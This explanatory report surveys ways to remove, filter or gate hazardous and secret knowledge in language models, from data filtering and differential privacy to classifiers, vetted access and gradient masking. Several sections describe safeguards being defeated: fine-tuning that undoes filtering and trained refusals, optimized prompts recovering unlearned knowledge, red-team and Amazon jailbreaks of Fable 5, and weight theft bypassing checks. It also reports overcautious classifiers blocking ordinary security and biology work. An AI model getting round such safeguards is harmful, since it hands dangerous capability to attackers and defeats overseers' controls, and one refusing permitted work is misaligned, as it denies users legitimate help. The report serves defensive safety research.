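Retraining a model without the data removes the knowledge from its weights by definition, and a company can often afford to do this for data it added by fine-tuning. Distillation into a fresh model came close to the same result in small experiments. Researchers have not shown that an edit that takes little compute can remove a chosen piece of knowledge from a large model's existing weights, spare the rest, and leave nothing for later training to recover.

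No one can certify that such an edit has worked, either. Deeb and Roger warn that their test can't prove removal, since a model might pass it while still storing each fact in a different place. As with extraction, a failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Stored knowledge is therefore unremovable in the sense that nobody can delete it and confirm that it is gone, except by retraining the model from scratch without it.

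## Can a model be trained so that it never holds the knowledge?

A model can largely be kept from learning sensitive knowledge if the developer acts before training starts. Developers keep out hazardous knowledge by removing chosen material from the training data, which is called data filtering. For secrets, they can delete the sensitive strings, remove repeated text, or train in a way that limits how much the model learns from any one record. But a model can still get filtered knowledge from its user, from a web search, or by working it out. The methods for secrets also work poorly for a fact that appears in many documents.

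### How a data filter works

A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, which is too many for people to read and too expensive for a large language model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, dealt with this by sorting in two stages:

1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Software then searched the training data for those terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, without further checks.
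2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text, scored the remaining documents. The filter removed those that scored above a chosen threshold.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more ordinary biology. The strictest version in the study skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more key terms, which made up 8.4% of the main pretraining data.

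The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate test that never showed the model the options together. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability in subjects other than biology.

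Anthropic tried a similar filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on its own pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best but was too expensive to run on all the data, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate. They then pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, filtering the data for only one model in each pair.

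The filter lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% and caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That advantage was less than nine points, so the experiment doesn't show what the filter would do to a model with expert knowledge. Adding Sonnet as a second check made the filter worse and slightly raised the hazardous score. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the invented documents they used to compare the classifiers.

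### Filtering single tokens

Both of those filters keep or remove whole documents, but a model can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, some of which quoted a little French, and it picked up basic French from the quotations. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens.

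The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaced the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

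With the stricter version, the biggest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, which Rathi and Radford call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and one free-form answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects were unaffected.

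The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Filtering was also sensitive to labelling mistakes. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

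In these experiments, the stricter version of token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, although removing its knowledge of the subject could have made this harder. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

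### Hard to tamper with, cheap to undo

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. The same fine-tuning didn't bring hazardous knowledge back in the filtered models.

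Rathi and Radford measured a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They compared their largest filtered models with a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to match an unfiltered model on medical text, while the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but they found that undoing it took few resources. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as an ordinary language model learns from text. These models help biologists design proteins and could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually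 publish the weights.

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. They removed viral proteins from the training data. In the strictest version, they also removed all close relatives of those proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

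Fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed that gap. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip, and cost $47 to $79. At the same price per unit of computation, fine-tuning the model with 650 million parameters cost about $15. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

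Maiwald and colleagues also put the cost of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about $50 for one run. Filtering can be the strongest safeguard of its kind and still be cheap to undo, because the alternatives are so weak. If undoing an unlearning method costs a few dollars, undoing a safeguard ten times stronger costs only tens of dollars. Fine-tuning also takes far less data than pretraining. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

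These prices don't include the data, which is where filtering differs most from unlearning. After RMU, the knowledge was still in the weights, so an attacker could recover it with harmless text. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. They estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and think truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

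The data missing from the protein models is easy to find. Most viral sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would pay for little more than the computing time to retrain a model on them. Filtering therefore protects best when access to the removed material is also restricted. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly didn't make up for the loss by learning from other families, which gives some support to this approach.

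But restricting the data would not prevent all recovery. Fine-tuning a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins improved its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's performance before any such fine-tuning.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. An agent that can search the web or open a user's files may therefore regain much of the knowledge that the filter removed.

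O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find a document through search could read it directly, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact on a single page, but less so when an agent can collect dozens of papers and explain to a beginner how they fit together.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

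A filtered model's ability to use text it is given is useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of hazardous but useful research only when a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher, is logged in. The knowledge would then be in a document store, so ordinary permission rules would work again, provided that other users' agents can't find the same papers through web search.

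### Knowledge a model can work out

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave documents that imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can put such hints together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between known cities and "City 50337", such as that it was 16,900 km from Sydney. The city was Paris, but no statement named it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away from it.

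After this training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and describe what people commonly ate there. It did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers compared these answers with those it gave when they swapped the names of the unknown places.

In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, and identified a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. But they were unreliable and failed to learn some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave both. These are old models, so their failures are weak evidence about what current ones would miss. A later study, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), found that models also use facts from earlier training to interpret new examples.

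The hidden facts in these tests were simple and already known, but in 2026 models found things that were new to the researchers using them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

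The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check the result within hours by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed more serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers. They also said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than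 planned.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If nobody had published a description of them, there was nothing specific for a data filter to remove. To prevent such discoveries by filtering, a developer would have to remove much of the mathematics and published cryptography that a model could reason from. That model would also be useless to people trying to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does.

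The companies responded with other controls. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks. All of these limit who can use a model or its results, or what the model will help with.

Cryptography may be an unusually easy field for this kind of discovery, because a model can test many of its ideas on a computer. Ideas for altering a virus usually have to be tested in a laboratory, which takes more time, materials and skill. Filtering might therefore remain effective for longer in biology, but the studies of filtered models did not test whether a highly capable model could reconstruct the missing biology by reasoning.

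### Scrubbing and removing duplicates

A secret such as a phone number can appear in a document about anything, so filtering by subject doesn't work for secrets. Developers can instead scrub the data, using software to find sensitive strings and delete or replace them. This works best for strings with a recognizable format, such as many access keys, and less well for diagnoses or salaries, which have no standard format. The surrounding text can also reveal what the software removed. For example, if a mayor's name is deleted from a letter that still mentions the town and the year, a reader can easily work out who the mayor was.

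*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research in which attackers used the surrounding context to reconstruct scrubbed details with high accuracy.

Developers can also remove duplicates, keeping one copy of any text that recurs. This helps because repetition strongly increases memorization, as the experiment with planted contact details showed. But software that looks for repeated passages can miss a phone number that appears in ten different letters. Segal and colleagues note that removing duplicates reduces memorization in practice but offers no guarantee.

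One proposed method for fine-tuned models does come with a guarantee. It fine-tunes two models on different data and combines their predictions so that the result stays close to both. Suppose one model has memorized a digit of a customer's account number and gives it a probability of 91%, while the other has never seen the number and gives each of the ten digits 10%. A standard way of combining them takes the lower probability for each digit and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which still gives the memorized digit 53%. Comparing each probability with what is typical for that model, instead of using the raw numbers, reduces this to 15%.

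The full method also replaces most of each model's predictions with those of the original model, keeping only the most important changes from fine-tuning. In tests, it gave the best protection of the methods compared, with no measurable loss of quality. But if the account number is in both sets of data, both models can memorize it. The protection also works only when the models' predictions are combined, so someone who obtains the weights can avoid it by querying each model separately.

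### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what training can reveal about any one record, and the limit applies to the weights themselves. Suppose that D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in a single record, and M is a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

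and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the factor is 1, so apart from δ the record makes no difference and the model can learn nothing from it. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 2 it is about 7.4, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

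To keep any single record from having much influence on the model, developers change the training step. The software calculates separately how each record in a batch would move the weights, and shrinks any movement that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the movements and adds random noise to hide each record's remaining influence before updating the weights. The model still learns patterns that many records share, because their movements add up while the noise largely cancels out.

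Google used this method to pretrain the 1-billion-parameter model VaultGemma. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain part of a document or several short ones.

Someone who knows nothing about a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it on the first try. If the number appeared in one such sequence in VaultGemma's training data, the guarantee limits an attacker's chance to about 7.5 in a billion, even if the attacker has the weights.

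The protection weakens quickly when the number recurs. Removing it from the data now means changing k sequences, one after another, and each change can multiply the probability by e^ε. The total factor is

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

and the allowance δ grows too. The table applies this general formula to the nine-digit number with VaultGemma's settings.

| Sequences containing the number | Factor e^(2k) | Highest chance of a correct first guess |
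|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000075% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.002% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real chance may be far lower. But after eleven appearances, this formula no longer rules out anything. This matters in practice because VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. A phone number on many different web pages could appear far more than seven times.

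A company that fine-tunes a model can reduce the problem by treating everything one customer wrote as a single record. This covers information that the customer repeats in their letters, but it usually requires more noise or less data per customer. It doesn't cover a fact about the customer that other people also mention.

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma with the fifty-token test on about a million samples of its training data. They found no memorized text, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, and the newer Gemma 3, had memorized a detectable amount.

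This protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma was the largest open-weight model anyone had trained this way from the start, and no larger one appears to have followed in 2026.

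Differential privacy does little to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. It is designed to let a model learn patterns shared across many documents, including a lesson that recurs in hundreds of biology papers.

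## Can checks on what a model says replace removal?

Some developers leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights because they can't remove it or because some customers need it. They then control who gets answers that draw on it. So far, these checks have worked fairly well for hazardous knowledge when the developer runs the model on its own computers. They work much less well for company secrets, and most of them stop working once someone else has the weights.

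### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the models' tests, confirms that both have the same weights. They differ in the software around them. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, some of which are lifted in Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable.

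The checks have to block a strong ability to write exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. In one test, the model had to write an exploit for an old version of part of the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that was already public.

Removing such abilities would also take them from the people who fix flaws, and it isn't obvious what a developer would remove. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

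### What happens to a flagged request

The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from both determine whether the conversation is blocked.

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable goes to an Opus model instead, and the user is told. Developers who use Fable through its API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they set up a fallback. In version 5.2, released in November 2026, most apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

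A fallback differs from an ordinary refusal because the answer comes from different weights, so Opus can't reveal what only Fable knows. But Opus can still do damage of its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known software flaws from a description with its own safeguards off, and 1% with them on.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to tell apart:

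- **Prohibited use**, such as making ransomware. The classifiers are meant to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, where a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Fable 5 was meant to block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems. The classifiers let many of these requests through and block many others.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging. Any blocks here are mistakes.

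Blocking some probably harmless requests gives the classifiers what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a small classifier error is less likely to release something dangerous. The second category has a different problem, because a hired tester and a criminal may type the same words, and who they are and what they have permission to do can't be determined from the request.

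### How often the checks fire

At launch, the checks fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, and most were probably false alarms. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, the checks catch every malicious session, and they fire in 5% of all sessions. They would flag 500 sessions in every 10,000, and 499 of those would be innocent.

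Security researchers soon complained. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

Biologists were affected more, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood pressure drug. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom, so the early steps of that research could look like work on a poison. In August, after several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic cut the number of biology queries that fall back to Opus by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about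 symptoms and lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

With Fable 5.1, released in September, users of the coding agent Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity checks, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs. Anthropic still didn't allow it to write exploits. The new checks blocked more defensive coding than those on Opus 5.

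By November, the safeguards seemed to reduce performance on other kinds of work only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

These revisions show the main practical advantage of checks over removal. Within weeks, Anthropic could change what the public was allowed to ask by retraining a small classifier. A developer who had filtered biology out of the training data and then wanted to allow medical questions would have to train the main model again.

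### How well they hold

In a benchmark of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work before it was blocked. The benchmark's purpose was also obvious, whereas an attacker would try to hide theirs.

Anthropic therefore had people try to get past the checks. The worst outcome would be a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to do most or all of the forbidden tasks. Some of the June tests used Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. The September results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

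| Tester | Model tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two bypasses, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, and some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one bypass | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
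| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that could be used as a weapon |

Nobody in these tests found a universal jailbreak. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers produced a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

The results are encouraging but limited. People in the bug bounties couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The UK institute, a government body, was still improving its attack when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not indefinitely. Its automated attacker, which could go back after a block, completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus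 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the harm was slight, since every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding.

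Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same reasoning. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets the lowest rating, however embarrassing it is. This makes sense for hazardous knowledge, where the danger depends on how much the model adds. It works poorly for secrets, because no weaker public model can supply a particular employee's diagnosis, and a single correct answer does all the harm.

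Keeping the checks secret is another way to make them harder to evade, but it has its own drawback. Fable's first safeguards against helping to build rival frontier models were hidden from users, but Anthropic soon replaced them with the usual visible fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the apology in which the company explains that hidden safeguards can be narrower because users can't probe them. Visible safeguards have to be broader, so they produce more false alarms.

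### Access for vetted users

A classifier can't tell a hired tester from a criminal, so Anthropic checks the person or organization instead. By version 5.2, it had two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Anthropic had earlier described vetting users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers, based on whether the organization was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how it protected information.

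The exemptions depend on the user's field. A biologist in the life sciences scheme gets lighter biology checks, but all other safeguards still apply. This is a permission system for knowledge in the weights, since users of the same model get different rules, but each exemption covers a whole field of work rather than single documents or facts. People can also benefit from a restricted model through other software. Anthropic's code-scanning product runs on Mythos and is open to all its enterprise customers, which raises the problem of a restricted model used inside an agent.

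Rules that let only some people use a model also require a way to check who the users are. Three days after the June launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

Checks can also leave a record, and a pattern of suspicious requests can reveal an attack that no single request would. Anthropic initially required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable and Mythos. Many businesses don't want a supplier to hold their prompts, and Anthropic has since developed a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. Wherever they are kept, the logs are another store of sensitive information and need their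 own permissions.

### Refusing by role

A company could apply the same idea to a model fine-tuned on its own documents. It would write training examples in which the prompt states the user's role. The model would learn to answer a payroll manager who asks about a salary and refuse a sales assistant who asks the same question. The company's software would identify the employee's role at login and add it to each prompt.

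A permission rule that relies on a role stated in the prompt is easy to set up and flexible, but the model enforces it by interpreting text. The role arrives in the same sequence of tokens as the user's words, so the rule has the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Models can also accept claims of authorization too readily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

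Even refusals that don't depend on a role sometimes fail. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% without any classifiers, a rate at which about 29 in every 1,000 harmful requests would get a harmful response. Those requests didn't involve company roles, so the figure is only a rough guide. But refusing by role is arguably harder, because the right response to the same question depends on who is asking, and the model has to apply the distinction to thousands of facts its training examples never mentioned.

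Rule changes are also a nuisance. If an employee moves to payroll, the software can give the model the employee's new role. But if the company restricts a report that everyone could read last month, the model may need retraining to treat the report's contents as restricted, whereas in a document store an administrator would edit one access control list.

Training a model to refuse leaves the information in its weights. Researchers recovered nearly whole books from commercial models that at first refused to recite them.

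### Permissions inside the model

Software can also set a permission level directly in the model's activations, so that the model doesn't have to read it in the prompt. In the simplest version, the software changes the activation at a chosen layer from h to

h′ = h + c·v

where v is a direction that makes the model less likely to use the restricted information, and c is a strength that depends on the user's clearance. For someone with full access, c is zero and the model behaves normally. The login system sets c, so a user can't change it by typing a false job title.

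Fable's probe is a related design that reads the activations without changing them. A company could give such a probe a stricter threshold for users with less clearance. Both designs need a pattern in the activations that marks the restricted material. Cyberattacks have much in common, and Anthropic could train its checks on many examples of them. But one restricted sales report may produce activations much like those of ten reports that everyone is allowed to read. Changing the activations enough to suppress that report could suppress the others too.

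Pushing activations in this way may not stop a determined user. The unlearning method RMU also pushes activations in a fixed direction, and Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hidden knowledge with a specially optimized prompt. RMU is built into the weights and has no user levels, so a permission system could be easier or harder to defeat.

### What an output filter can recognize

A filter on the finished answer doesn't depend on the model following its rules, and it works well for secrets with a fixed format. Payment card numbers, for example, have a built-in check. Starting from the right, software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number programmers use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, which makes 30.

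Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the checksum used for card numbers, so a filter can find likely card numbers with few false alarms. The filter checks only the digits, so it needs no information about the card's owner or how the model got the number. The same approach works for many access keys.

Suppose a model answers, "The Leeds office will close in March." It may have learned this from a confidential board paper, a press release or an employee's public post, or it may have guessed. Whether a particular reader is allowed to see the answer depends on where the information came from, which the sentence doesn't show. Retrieval software can record which document it pasted into the prompt and check that document's access control list, but a model's weights contain no record of which document a fact came from.

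A filter could compare each answer with the company's restricted documents. That would catch copied passages, but it could miss paraphrases and block harmless public statements that share wording with a restricted document. A filter that compares meanings would catch more paraphrases, but it still couldn't tell whether the model had drawn on a restricted board paper or a public press release. It would also need access to every restricted document, so the company would have to protect the filter too. Some leaks are also too short to compare with any document, such as a "yes" when a colleague asks whether someone is seriously ill.

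The company could avoid having to trace sentences by copying Anthropic's fallback. The company's software would send anyone without clearance to a model that had never been trained on the restricted documents. This would control access to the weights instead of controlling individual answers.

### When the weights leave the building

Every classifier, probe and output filter described here is separate from the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without these checks. The checks therefore can't protect a model once its developer has published the weights.

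Someone who steals a model's weights can also avoid these checks. In its June system card, Anthropic concedes that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. The company didn't think such states were making this a priority. Its outside testers, however skilled, were testing safeguards that a thief with the weights would not face.

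Trained refusals are stored in the weights, so they remain when the model is copied, but they do little to stop someone who can fine-tune it. Łucki and colleagues undid most of the effect by fine-tuning on only ten harmless examples.

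## Can knowledge be confined to a part of the model that can be switched off?

Researchers have trained small models so that most knowledge specific to a subject, such as virology, ends up in a known group of weights. A developer can switch that group off for the public and leave it on for a vetted laboratory, or delete it before publishing the model. In experiments, this removed a subject about as thoroughly as filtering it out of the training data, and one training run was enough for all the versions. But the largest model tested had only 5 billion parameters, and some subjects were removed much more cleanly than others.

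The developer has to plan the separation before training, because ordinary training doesn't store a fact in one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model can rely on different weights for the same fact, depending on the task. Deleting the weights used for one task could therefore leave the model able to recall the fact in another.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every passage can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, lets chosen text change only chosen weights. In its simplest form, the software works out the usual change to each weight and multiplies it by a number called a mask:

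change to the weight = mask × usual change

If the mask is 1, training on the text updates the weight as normal. If the mask is 0, the text doesn't change the weight, although the weight is still used to predict the text. After training, the developer deletes the weights reserved for the unwanted subject.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one position among the numbers that pass between a model's layers. After training, that position was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once some weights are good at predicting text about a subject, they also help predict related text that nobody labelled. That leaves fewer errors to correct, so the other weights learn less about the subject.

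They also tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on biology text, so the researchers trained the model a little more to repair it. They then trained it briefly on two hazardous biology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. Afterward, its loss on hazardous biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

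### Selective gradient masking

A more thorough version came in December 2025 from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats training text in three ways:

- **Text labelled as the unwanted subject.** The whole model predicts it, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- **Text confidently labelled as something else.** The software sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
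- **Everything else.** The whole model predicts it and learns from it as usual.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

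After removal, the masked model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. The filtered models did as well as one trained with 4% to 5%. On the neighbouring subjects, masking reduced performance as much as a 38% cut in training compute would, compared with 7% for the lighter filter and 67% for the stricter one. On general knowledge, the loss was equivalent to a cut of about 5%, whereas the filtered models improved because they used the saved compute to train on other articles.

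The masked model was also as hard to retrain as the strictly filtered one. Both needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, while a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million.

Masking's main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish while leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A data filter would have left all of those tokens in the training data. The masked model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

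Absorption appears to be the reason. When the researchers ran unlabelled Spanish text through a trained model with no masks, the text produced much larger changes in the reserved weights, relative to their size, than in the others. What the model learns from text that the labelling misses therefore still goes mostly into the part that the developer will delete.

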